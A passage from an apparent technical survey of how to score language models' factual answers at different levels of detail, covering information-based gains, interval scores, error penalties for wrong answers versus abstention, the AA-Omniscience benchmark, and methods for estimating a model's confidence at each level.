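Computer vision researchers had used the same idea more than a decade earlier. Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, wanted an image classifier that could label a hard photo "mammal" when it could not tell a kangaroo from a zebra. They arranged the categories in a tree, with the most specific ones as leaves and "entity" at the root. A label is correct if it is the true leaf or any category above it. The reward for a correct label is

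reward = log₂(all leaves) − log₂(leaves under the label)

and a wrong label earns nothing. In a tree with four leaves (dog, bird, car and boat), "dog" earns 2 bits, "animal" 1 bit and "entity" 0.

Deng and colleagues looked for the classifier that earns the most reward while reaching a required accuracy. Their algorithm estimates the probability of each leaf and adds these up to get the probability of each broader category. It then adds the same bonus to every reward and picks the label with the highest value of (reward + bonus) × probability. Suppose "dog" has a reward of 2 and a probability of 0.45, "animal" has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.85, and "entity" has a reward of 0 and a probability of 1. Without a bonus, the algorithm picks "dog", which scores 0.90 against 0.85 for "animal". With a bonus of 1, it picks "animal", which scores 1.70 against 1.35 for "dog". With a bonus of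 10, it picks "entity", which scores 10 against 9.35 for "animal". A larger bonus makes the rewards relatively more alike, so the choice depends more on probability. The algorithm searches for the bonus that just meets the accuracy target.

On a dataset with 57 leaf categories, a conventional classifier that always named a leaf was right 39.1% of the time. Deng and colleagues divide the average reward by the maximum, as in the normalized gain, so this classifier's information score was also 0.391. With a target of 90% accuracy, their classifier named a leaf for 27% of the images and one of five basic classes, such as "dog" or "cat", for 49%. On average, it conveyed as much information as a classifier that always correctly named a group of 14.57 leaves, a score of about 0.34. Accuracy more than doubled, while the information score fell by about a seventh. On a harder dataset with 7,404 leaves,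 the classifier with the same target answered only "entity" for 17% of the images.

### Equal probabilities and incomplete counts

In all three measures, the counts reflect uncertainty only if the possibilities are equally likely. Goren and colleagues call this assumption a simplification that lets them estimate uncertainty from the size of a set alone. By their figures, 15% of the people in Wikidata who were born in England were born in London, so replacing "England" with "London" adds 2.74 bits. Ellinger and Groh instead treat all cities as equally likely, and their average country has 32 of them, so naming the right city adds 5 bits, however large the city is. A model that doesn't know someone's birthplace and guesses the country's biggest city will be right fairly often, and each correct guess will earn the full 5 bits.

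Dates have a similar problem. Ellinger and Groh's score gives "the 20th century" 3.32 bits as the answer to when David Lean died. A reader who knows that Lean was a film director might have been 90% sure of that already. For that reader, the answer carries log₂(1 / 0.9), or 0.15 bits. A better prior would reflect the information in the question, but an evaluator would then have to estimate separate probabilities for each question.

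The sets of possibilities depend on who compiled them. Adding ten dog breeds to Deng and colleagues' tree makes "dog" a less informative label, though the photos haven't changed. Ellinger and Groh's 1,092 cities are places where prominent people were born or died, so a country can look small because the dataset includes few people from it.

Wikidata, too, lists only a small fraction of the people who have ever lived. If it misses the same share of people everywhere, the gaps affect the normalized score but not the number of bits. Suppose the true number of people were 1,000 times higher, both in London and overall. "Born in London" would still carry 9.25 bits, because the ratio between the two counts would not change. But the starting uncertainty would rise from 23.56 to 33.52 bits, so the normalized score would fall from 0.39 to 0.28. The score for "born in England" would fall from 0.28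 to 0.19, so the order would stay the same. Uneven gaps are a bigger problem. If Wikidata covers Londoners more fully than people born elsewhere, both the bits and the normalized score for "born in London" will be too low.

Goren and colleagues checked the Wikidata counts for 500 claims against estimates by a GPT-6 Astra agent that could search the web. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75, and for about half the claims they differed by less than 0.05. The average difference was 0.135, slightly more than the difference in score between "born in London" and "born in England". For a claim about a person, an error of that size means the count is off by a factor of about nine. The errors went in both directions, and the Wikidata scores were only 0.027 higher on average. Wikidata counts therefore seem good enough for averages over many claims but unreliable for comparing two individual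 claims.

A human annotator also estimated counts for 100 of the claims, and the resulting scores had a similar correlation with the Wikidata scores, 0.80. The human's scores had a correlation of 0.9998 with the agent's. Independent estimates of how many people fit a vague description would rarely agree so closely, so the human and the agent may have relied on the same web pages. If they did, the human check adds little to the agent's.

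### Numbers given as ranges

An answer to a numerical question can be a range with any endpoints, such as "between 140 and 150". An evaluator could put the width of the range into the gain formula, but that would not separate a range that narrowly misses the truth from one that is far off. Forecasters use the interval score, which takes the size of the miss into account. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it back to work from 1968 and 1972 and derive it from a general theory of scoring, which they published as a journal article in 2007. Written as a cost, the score is

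cost = width + (2 / α) × distance by which the range misses the truth

where α is the share of ranges that may miss, so α is 0.1 for 90% ranges. The distance is zero if the range contains the truth. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front so that higher scores are better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the more recent literature treats lower scores as better.

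For example, the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987. The range "50 to 300" contains the true number, so its penalty is just its width, 250. The range "140 to 150" has a width of 10 and misses by 9. If these are meant as 90% ranges, the miss adds 20 × 9 = 180, for a total penalty of 190, so the narrow range does better despite being wrong. If they are meant as 95% ranges, the miss adds 40 × 9 = 360, for a total of 370, so the wide range does better.

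The factor 2 / α gives forecasters a reason to report their ranges honestly. Raising the upper end of a range by one unit always adds one point to the penalty, but it also removes 2 / α points if the truth lies above the range. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the probability that the truth lies above the range is more than α / 2. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty stops where that probability equals α / 2. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so a 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

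Gneiting and Raftery used a simulation to show why accuracy and average width are not enough to judge a set of ranges. They generated 100,000 forecasts of a quantity that is much harder to predict at some times than at others, and compared three ways of setting 95% ranges. All three contained the true value about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges, averaging 3.79 units, had an average penalty of 10.64, while a method with slightly wider ranges, averaging 4.00 units, had a penalty of 9.55. The narrowest method kept its average width low by shrinking its range to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. The ranges that did best were wider when the forecast was more uncertain.

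The interval score measures width in the units of the question, not in bits. Narrowing a date from 100 years to 10 lowers the width term by 90, and narrowing it from 10 years to 1 lowers it by 9, although each step adds 3.32 bits. An evaluator can't meaningfully average scores in years with scores in feet. The normalized gain avoids this problem because it has no units.

### How people trade width against error

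The two ranges for the United Nations come from an experiment in Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). They told respondents the correct answer, 159, and asked which estimate was better. About 90% chose "140 to 150", which was wrong. Across three studies in which people ranked estimates, the preferences fitted a model that adds accuracy and informativeness together, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other.

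Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, measure accuracy relative to the precision the speaker claims. They divide the distance between the truth and the middle of the range by the range's width. For "120 to 140", the truth is 29 away from the middle and the width is 20, so the ratio is about 1.5. For "130 to 132", the error is almost the same, but the narrower range raises the ratio to 14. The ratio has no units, so they could combine it across questions about dates, heights and prices.

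They then tested how people choose the width of their estimates, using 42 general-knowledge questions. One group of 44 students chose between preset units, such as a decade or a century, and answered as if a friend had asked. A second group gave ranges that they were supposed to be 95% sure contained the answer, and a third gave a best guess with a margin of error. The three groups' ranges contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. The second group's ranges were not significantly wider than the others', although its members had been asked to be much more certain. To reach 95%, a typical member of that group would have had to make every range 17 times wider.

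By the standard of calibration, these students were badly overconfident, but they did give wider ranges when they were less certain. In the first group, the correlation between width and error was 0.82. The coarsest unit covered every possible answer, but ranges in the other units, fine or coarse, contained the truth at broadly similar rates, between 37% and 56%. If the students had given their best guess in the finest unit every time, they would have been right on 5% of the questions. Yaniv and Foster conclude that people use the width of a range to signal how large an error to expect, not to set a firm boundary.

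Evaluators of language models shouldn't simply copy this preference. The respondents in the United Nations experiment knew the answer and could see that "140 to 150" was close. Someone who relies on a model usually can't check, and may treat the range as a guarantee. Closeness also means less for many of the questions in this field, such as those that ask for a novelist's name, than for questions with numerical answers, such as a birth year.

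People also put informativeness first when they know very little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let respondents choose how coarse their answers were. Respondents often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, especially on questions they knew little about. An answer coarse enough for them to be confident in would have been too vague to be worth giving. When they were allowed to answer "don't know", they could avoid choosing between a vague answer and an overly precise one.

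## Scoring wrong answers and "I don't know"

The normalized gain described above scores only correct answers, so an evaluator scoring a whole test also needs values for wrong answers and for abstentions, such as "I don't know". Ellinger and Groh give an abstention 0 and subtract a point for any wrong answer, however coarse, because it may mislead the reader. Yona and colleagues give wrong answers and abstentions 0 for informativeness, and leave abstentions out when they calculate accuracy. These values determine how confident a model should be before it answers and how much detail it should give.

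### How much confidence an answer needs

Let p be the probability that an answer is correct, G its gain if it is, and c the error penalty. The answer earns G with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p:

expected utility = pG − c(1 − p) = p(G + c) − c

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better on average when

p > c / (c + G)

With the gains for dates, this gives the following minimum confidence for each level:

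| Answer | Gain | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.000 | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| Month | 0.733 | 41% | 58% | 80% |
| Year | 0.539 | 48% | 65% | 85% |
| Decade | 0.360 | 58% | 74% | 89% |
| Century | 0.180 | 74% | 85% | 94% |

Without a penalty, the minimum is zero at every level, so even a wild guess scores at least as well as "I don't know".

A coarser answer needs more confidence to be worth giving, because a wrong century loses as many points as a wrong full date, while a correct century earns less than a fifth as many as a correct full date. Suppose a question is about one of two people who have the same name but were born in different centuries. A model can give both birth dates correctly but is only 60% confident about which person is meant, so its confidence is 60% at every level of detail. With a penalty of 1, its expected utility is 0.20 for the full date, −0.08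 for the year and −0.29 for the century. Giving a coarser answer is a mistake here because it gives up information without reducing the risk of error.

A model's confidence usually rises as its answers get coarser, so it has to choose a level of detail. The formula's final −c is the same at every level, so the best level is the one with the highest p(G + c). Giving the year instead of the day raises the expected score only if it multiplies the model's confidence by more than (1 + c) / (0.539 + c). That factor is 1.85 without a penalty, 1.30 with a penalty of 1 and 1.13 with a penalty of 3. A higher penalty therefore favors coarser answers, even though each of them needs more confidence to beat abstaining.

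Ellinger and Groh built their training examples by applying their 80% rule at every level instead of using these thresholds. If a model is 75% sure of the day and 82% sure of the year, their rule selects the year, even though its expected utility is 0.26 and the day's is 0.50. But a single threshold is simpler to apply, and 80% gave the highest average utility of the four thresholds they compared, which ranged from 70% to 100%.

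### One set of confidence values under five scores

Suppose a model is asked for a birth date and is 50% confident of the day, 60% of the month, 85% of the year, 95% of the decade and 99% of the century. The table gives the expected score of each answer under five schemes, with the highest in bold. GRANOLA's score has no penalty. In InFact, Cohen and colleagues use a training reward that combines the 1/√j weights with a penalty of 1 and gives abstentions 0.

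| Answer | Gain, no penalty | Gain, penalty of 1 | GRANOLA, λ = 0.3 | GRANOLA, λ = 0.1 | InFact reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.50 × 1 = **0.500** | 0.500 − 0.50 = 0.000 | 0.50 × 1 = **0.500** | 0.50 × 1 = 0.500 | 0.50 × 1 − 0.50 = 0.000 |
| Month | 0.60 × 0.733 = 0.440 | 0.440 − 0.40 = 0.040 | 0.60 × 0.741 = 0.445 | 0.60 × 0.905 = 0.543 | 0.60 × 0.707 − 0.40 = 0.024 |
| Year | 0.85 × 0.539 = 0.458 | 0.458 − 0.15 = **0.308** | 0.85 × 0.549 = 0.467 | 0.85 × 0.819 = 0.696 | 0.85 × 0.577 − 0.15 = 0.340 |
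| Decade | 0.95 × 0.360 = 0.342 | 0.342 − 0.05 = 0.292 | 0.95 × 0.407 = 0.387 | 0.95 × 0.741 = **0.704** | 0.95 × 0.500 − 0.05 = 0.425 |
| Century | 0.99 × 0.180 = 0.178 | 0.178 − 0.01 = 0.168 | 0.99 × 0.301 = 0.298 | 0.99 × 0.670 = 0.663 | 0.99 × 0.447 − 0.01 = **0.433** |

The model's beliefs are the same in every column, but the best answer ranges from the exact day to the century. So if a model answers "the 20th century", an evaluator can't tell whether it lacks more precise information or was trained with a score that favors caution.

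The penalty for errors and the weight given to each level of detail both affect which answer a score favors. InFact's reward and the gain with a penalty of 1 penalize an error equally, but InFact gives a correct century 0.447 of the credit for a full date, while the gain gives it 0.180. GRANOLA's score with λ at 0.1 favors the decade even without a penalty, because it subtracts so little for each step to a coarser level. It would never favor abstaining, however unsure the model was.

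With the normalized gain, the best answer for this model is the day if the penalty is below about 0.12, the year up to 1.17, the decade up to 4.1 and the century up to 17.8. Above that, it should abstain. It should never give the month, because the year is much more likely to be right. With a penalty of 1, the year's expected score is only 0.016 higher than the decade's, and if the model's confidence in the year were 83% instead of 85%, the decade would score higher. Small calibration errors can therefore change which level looks best, though they lower the expected score only slightly when the options score so similarly.

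### How the penalty changes the ranking of models

Ellinger and Groh checked how much their results depend on the penalty. Using both a penalty of 1 and no penalty, they scored four models before and after fine-tuning that trained them to match detail to confidence. The table below gives the scores before and after fine-tuning, multiplied by 100. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the penalty at which the two versions would score the same.

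| Questions and model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Tie at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, LFM2.5-1.2B | 12.0 → 18.0 | −73.5 → 3.5 | – |
| Dates, Ministral 3 3B | 37.5 → 40.0 | −23.8 → 29.6 | – |
| Dates, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0 → 57.0 | 20.0 → 37.5 | 0.10 |
| Dates, Gemma 4 31B | 45.8 → 51.4 | −2.6 → 15.5 | – |
| Places, LFM2.5-1.2B | 30.8 → 17.8 | −34.1 → 9.5 | 0.23 |
| Places, Ministral 3 3B | 43.9 → 11.1 | −12.0 → 4.8 | 0.66 |
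| Places, Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2 → 30.2 | −19.3 → 12.5 | 0.24 |
| Places, Gemma 4 31B | 59.0 → 55.5 | 19.2 → 16.5 | 4.4 |

Adding a penalty moves the fine-tuned model ahead of the original in four of the eight rows: Qwen on dates and the three smaller models on places. Fine-tuning helps the other three models on dates with or without the penalty. It does not help Gemma on places in either case.

The difference between a model's two scores is its error rate, so the table also shows why the reversals occur. On places, the original Ministral was wrong 56% of the time and the fine-tuned version only 6%. But the fine-tuned version answered only 32% of the questions correctly and gave no answer to the remaining 62%. The original model is the better choice if a wrong place does the user less than two-thirds as much harm as a correct city does good.

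The penalty also affected how they trained the models. In a trial with LFM2.5-1.2B, leaving out the training examples that said "I don't know" raised accuracy on dates from 64% to 79% but lowered utility from 8.3 to 1.4.

Even a small penalty for wrong answers can decide which method scores higher when the ranking would otherwise depend on the level weights. With λ at 1, DRAG scored slightly below greedy decoding on GRANOLA's informativeness but made fewer errors, so a penalty of 0.2 is enough to give it the higher score. If evaluators report the average gain without a penalty, along with the shares of wrong answers and abstentions, readers can apply the penalty that suits their use.

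### Choosing a penalty

The formula doesn't set the size of the penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest basing it on the confidence an answer should have. They looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, abstaining is never a model's best choice, whatever its confidence, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know".

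They propose that each question state a confidence target t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, while a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. This is the threshold formula from earlier in this section with G set to 1 and solved for c. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that matches a target of 67%.)

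Kalai and colleagues argue that the penalty should ideally reflect the real harm of an error, but that the harm varies too much between uses to make this practical. They think stating the target matters more than getting it exactly right. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains more scores better when the penalty is high, and one that guesses more scores better when it is low, as in the comparison above. If the instructions state the target, a single model can adapt to each target and do best at all of them.

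Their scheme has only three outcomes: correct, incorrect and "I don't know". They acknowledge that these categories are incomplete and ignore the size of an error. On an answer ladder, a single penalty can't enforce the same confidence target at every level, because coarser answers earn fewer points. Enforcing the same target would require a penalty of G × t/(1 − t). For a target of 75%, that is 3 points for a wrong day, 1.6 for a wrong year and 0.5 for a wrong century. A wrong century would then lose the fewest points, although it is usually the furthest from the truth. A fixed penalty avoids this but requires more confidence for coarser answers. Ellinger and Groh list their fixed penalty as a limitation, because the value of information depends on context.

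A confidence target also doesn't fully determine the level of detail. Kalai and colleagues want a model to give the most useful response in which its confidence is at least t, which they call behavioral calibration. An auditor could test for it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different targets. With a target of 75%, the model in the five-score example would give the year, the most detailed answer in which its confidence is above the target. But with the matching fixed penalty of 3, the expected utility is only 0.01 for the year and 0.19 for the decade, so a model that maximizes its score would choose the decade.

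Deng and colleagues instead set a target for the whole test. Their image classifier picks the label with the highest (reward + bonus) × probability, and their algorithm adjusts the bonus to reach the target. Since this formula has the same form as p(G + c), the bonus acts as an error penalty. The label "entity" serves as "I don't know" because it is always right and has zero reward. The bonus and the penalty differ only in units. In the tree with four leaves, a correct leaf earns 2 bits, so a bonus of 1 bit corresponds to a penalty of 0.5 on the normalized scale.

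For a 90% accuracy target, the highest bonus the algorithm tries is 9 on the normalized scale, the same as the penalty that Kalai and colleagues derive from a 90% confidence target. At this value, the classifier gives a label only if it is at least 90% likely to be right, so its overall accuracy should also reach 90%. A lower value is often enough, because near-certain labels raise the average accuracy enough to offset less certain ones. An accuracy target for a whole test is therefore less strict than the same confidence target for every answer.

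Deng and colleagues proved that their method conveys the most information possible at the required accuracy, as long as its probabilities are correct and vary enough between images. They also tested an alternative that picks the most specific label above a fixed confidence threshold, much like the 80% rule for training examples. The proof means that this alternative can match their method but not beat it. But they needed a separate set of images with known labels to find the bonus. An evaluator who used the method for questions would need a similar set of questions with known answers, and would have to find the bonus again if the questions changed.

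### How a current test treats coarse answers

AA-Omniscience, a widely reported test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes errors but gives no credit for a coarser true answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell models that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't state the penalty. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

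index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so the penalty is 1, and answering pays off when the model is more than 50% confident. The test also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right. In the first results, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly but made fewer errors, and it had the highest index, 4.8. GPT-5 would have ranked above Claude 4.1 Opus if the penalty for a wrong answer had been less than about 0.2 times the credit for a correct one.

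A model that never answered would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models tested. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a future version could halve the penalty. Scores have since risen. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page listed GPT-6 Astra first with an index of 44, so a model that never answered would be far behind the leaders.

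Hallucination rates still differ widely. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that at maximum effort the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the accuracy, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In September, the lowest rate on the results page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

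An answer marked partially correct counts the same as "I don't know" in both measures. It adds nothing to the index, and in the hallucination rate it appears only in the denominator. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The reply "25" is partially correct, so a model that is sure of the whole number but not the decimal scores no better with "25" than with "I don't know". A fall in the hallucination rate therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to abstain or to give less precise but true answers.

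Some coarse answers score worse than an abstention. One question about a version of NumPy, a software library, has the reference answer "1.5.0". The grading instructions describe "1.5" as "correct but incomplete", yet mark it incorrect, so it loses a full point. The instructions are also inconsistent about extra detail. They mark "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million, but accept "100.2 million" for 100 million. The firm can reasonably defend a strict standard, because its questions specify the form of the answer, and someone who needs an exact version number may have no use for "1.5". But the test then measures whether a model abstains when it should, not whether it can adjust its level of detail.

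Tests also differ in what they count as declining to answer, which can change a hedged reply's score by a full point. In one example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, the model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as not attempted and scores 0. Ellinger and Groh treat any candidate that a model offers as an answer, even a hedged one. Under their rules, "Possibly York or Bath" scores −1 even if one of the two is right, because their system can't assign a pair of alternatives to a level. They used GPT-6 Luna to separate answers from abstentions when a reply could not be parsed. It agreed with human labels on 59 of 60 replies, so the difference between the two tests comes from their rules rather than from labeling errors.

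## Estimating a model's confidence at each level of detail

To judge whether a model chose the right level of detail, an evaluator needs its confidence at every level, not just in the full answer. Suppose a model gives "14 March 1879" with 45% confidence. Its confidence in the year might be close to 100%, which would make "1879" a good answer. But it might also be no higher than its confidence in the full date, and then "I don't know" may be better.

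Confidence estimates also shouldn't fall as the answer gets coarser. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property "entailment monotonicity" and tests for it. Evaluators can't assume that a model's estimates obey such rules. In one classification task in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B gave an average probability of 0.11 that the label was "entailment" and 0.42 that it wasn't, although the two should add up to 1. That label was the worst case for this model.

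### Agreement among samples

Confidence estimates from sampling can't fall as answers get coarser. The evaluator asks the model the same question many times and counts how many answers imply each value. An answer that implies a day also implies its month and year, so the year's count is at least as high as the day's.

Ellinger and Groh sample 20 answers and select the finest value that at least 16 of them imply. They illustrate the idea with Einstein's birth date. Suppose nine answers say 14 March 1879, five say 10 March 1879, three say 14 April 1879, one says only 1879, and two say 14 March 1878. The counts are then:

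| Level | Most common value | Samples | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 14 March 1879 | 9 | 45% |
| Month | March 1879 | 14 | 70% |
| Year | 1879 | 18 | 90% |
| Decade | 1870s | 20 | 100% |
| Century | 19th century | 20 | 100% |

The counts for the day and month are below 16, so the rule selects 1879. The most common date is correct, but the model produced it less than half the time. DRAG would have a language model merge the same samples instead of counting them.

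If at least 16 answers contain a usable value but no value reaches the threshold, the rule selects "I don't know". If fewer than 16 are usable, Ellinger and Groh drop the question. A threshold above one half prevents the values selected at different levels from contradicting each other. If 16 of 20 answers support one value and 16 support another, at least 12 support both, so the selected day must fall within the selected year.

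The same rule selects very different levels of detail for different models. Excluding "I don't know" answers, 59% of the date values it selected for Gemma 4 31B were exact days and 2% were centuries. For the much smaller LFM2.5-1.2B, 5% were exact days and 40% were centuries.

Twenty samples give only a rough estimate. A value that the model would produce 70% of the time in the long run has about a 24% chance of appearing in at least 16 of the 20 samples. One that it would produce 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of appearing in fewer than 16.

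For places, a program looks up each city's country in Wikidata, so 20 answers that name different German cities count as full agreement on Germany. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that this requires an extra assumption, namely that a model that names a city also knows its country.

### Choosing the agreement threshold

In the Einstein example, a 70% threshold would select March 1879, 80% and 90% would select the year, and 100% would select the decade. Ellinger and Groh compared these four thresholds on their development questions. The table shows the average utility of the selected values, multiplied by 100 and with an error penalty of 1. It also shows coverage, defined here as the share of questions for which the rule selected a value or "I don't know". The figures for dates and places are averages over the four models, calculated from Ellinger and Groh's results.

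| Threshold | Dates: utility | Dates: coverage | Places: utility | Places: coverage | Overall: utility | Overall: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 29.7 | 94% | 41.6 | 85% | 35.7 | 89% |
| 80% | 33.1 | 89% | 40.9 | 75% | 37.0 | 82% |
| 90% | 36.3 | 83% | 36.6 | 61% | 36.5 | 72% |
| 100% | 37.6 | 59% | 31.0 | 34% | 34.3 | 46% |

Overall utility peaks at a threshold of 80%, but it rises with the threshold for dates and falls for places. An evaluator who could set the two thresholds separately would therefore not choose 80% for either on utility alone. Coverage falls in both cases, probably because a stricter threshold allows fewer answers without a usable date or place. Disagreement among samples can't explain much of the fall, since "I don't know" counts as covered. For LFM2.5-1.2B, requiring all 20 answers to agree left only 9% of the place questions covered.

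Each utility figure is an average over the questions that its threshold covers, so the rows are based on different sets of questions. The figures are also measurements of the selected values, not of models trained on them. Ellinger and Groh did not retrain their models at other thresholds, so the table can't show which threshold would produce the best model.

### Recognizing a supplied answer

Counting samples requires a program that can tell when two answers imply the same coarser value. This is practical when the answers are dates or places, but hard when they are authors or company founders. In the harder cases, Ellinger and Groh test whether a model recognizes a correct answer when they supply it.

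One method compares the correct answer at each level of a GRANOLA-EQ answer ladder with 20 distractors, which are answers at the same level to other questions of the same kind. For the author of *The Golden Gate*, "Alistair MacLean" is compared with 20 other names and "a Scottish novelist" with 20 other descriptions. The method excludes distractors that overlap heavily in wording with the correct answer or appear on a ladder with it, since those might also be true. The model then assigns a probability to each candidate as a reply to the question. A level passes only if the correct answer is more probable than all 20 distractors under the original question and two rewordings.

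The test starts at the coarsest level and moves to finer ones until one fails. If "a novelist" and "a Scottish novelist" pass but "Alistair MacLean" fails, the result is "a Scottish novelist". Because the test stops at the first failure, a finer level can't pass when a coarser one has failed.

Ranking the 21 candidates at random would put the correct one first about 5% of the time under a single wording, and less often under all three. Few levels pass, so the final training sets held only 69 to 85 recognized answers per model, about three-quarters of them at the coarsest level. Adding these answers to LFM2.5-1.2B's training still raised its accuracy by 5 points on dates and 11 on places, but raised utility by at most 1 point.

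The test gives a pass or a fail, not a probability, and requires the correct answer in advance. It can also miss a false belief, because "Alistair MacLean" can still rank first if the wrong author the model would name is not among the distractors. Ellinger and Groh note that preferring an answer to distractors does not show that a model could produce it unaided.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each one. The usual way to combine these is the mean token log-probability:

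mean log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ) / m

where m is the number of tokens and each p is a token's probability given the question and the tokens before it. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the probabilities. This needs only one answer, so it is much cheaper than sampling 20.

The geometric mean of the token probabilities isn't the probability that the whole answer is right. Suppose a model writes "14 March 1879" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95. Their product, the probability of producing exactly this text, is 0.43, but their geometric mean is 0.75. If the model adds four tokens with probability 1, such as "He was born on", the geometric mean rises to 0.89, although the model is no surer of the day.

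Token probabilities are also hard to use at coarser levels. A model that nearly always gives full dates will assign a low probability to the bare reply "1879", even if every date it might give is in that year. The bare year can then score below the full date, which breaks the rule that confidence can't fall as answers get less specific. To estimate confidence in the year, the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all the answers that imply it. Sampling approximates that sum.

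### Confidence stated in words

The evaluator can also ask the model how sure it is, as Goren and colleagues do for individual claims in long answers. They ask the model to explain briefly why each claim is likely or doubtful, then to score its confidence in the claim from 0 to 100. For each doubtful claim, the model writes a series of coarser versions and scores them together. The instructions include the original claim's score and require any claim that the original implies to score at least as high.

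This keeps the levels in order, but the order then shows only that the model followed instructions. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model that sees all the candidate answers together can make its scores consistent by simple arithmetic, so their consistency no longer indicates anything about its knowledge. Because models are suggestible about unfamiliar topics, the paper's method has the model invent alternative answers and score them separately. If a model gives 80% to one birth year, 70% to a second and 50% to a third, the total is 200%, and scaling the scores to add up to 100% would cut the first to 40%.

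The rule also applies only if each coarser claim follows from the finer one. Goren and colleagues checked 582 coarsening steps by hand and found 96.2% valid. Most of the invalid steps changed a different part of the claim.

They compared three confidence measures on biographies written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: stated confidence, mean log-probability and P(True). For P(True), the model is asked whether a claim is true or false, and the probability of "True" is divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AURC is the share of wrong claims, averaged over different amounts of the original information that the method retains, so lower is better.

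| Measure | AURC × 100 | AUROC, original claims | AUROC, with coarser versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 44.3 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean log-probability | 52.3 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| P(True) | 69.4 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Stated confidence did best on all three counts. P(True) was worse than guessing on the original claims. The comparison covers one model and one set of prompts. Goren and colleagues left out sample agreement because they wanted measures that need only a single output.

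Smaller models may give the opposite result. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked only for a percentage. A measure based on token probabilities separated their right and wrong answers substantially better than their stated confidence did. Goren and colleagues tested larger models and asked for reasons first, so it isn't clear whether model size or the prompt matters more. An evaluator should compare the measures on the model in question.

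### False beliefs that a model repeats

All of these methods can give high confidence to a false answer. When Ellinger and Groh sampled Gemma 4 31B on where the Kenyan president Jomo Kenyatta died, all 20 answers were Nairobi, but he died in Mombasa. "Kenya" would have been correct, but the rule did not choose it because the samples all agreed on a city. More samples would not have helped, as with Harold Urey's birth year.

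Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. A model may correctly answer that Barack Obama studied in Chicago because the two names often occur together in its training text, but the same association can lead it to say that he was born there. The researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, then stopped the model from using the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They attributed a wrong answer to a learned association if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, which was the case for 1,406 of 8,787 errors.

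They then measured how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, again by AUROC:

| Signal (LLaMA-3-8B) | Errors from learned associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Even direct access to the model's internal states helped little with the first kind. Cheang and colleagues conclude that these states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether the answer is true. Mistral-7B gave similar results.

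Cheang and colleagues found that errors from learned associations are more common in answers about well-known people. These errors made up 1% of answers about the people with the fewest Wikipedia views and 14% of answers about those with the most. Other errors fell from 94% of answers to 34%, so association errors rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. Ellinger and Groh's date and place questions are all about prominent people, for whom association errors are most common. But Cheang and colleagues graded answers only as right or wrong, so their results don't show how often a wrong birth date had the right year.

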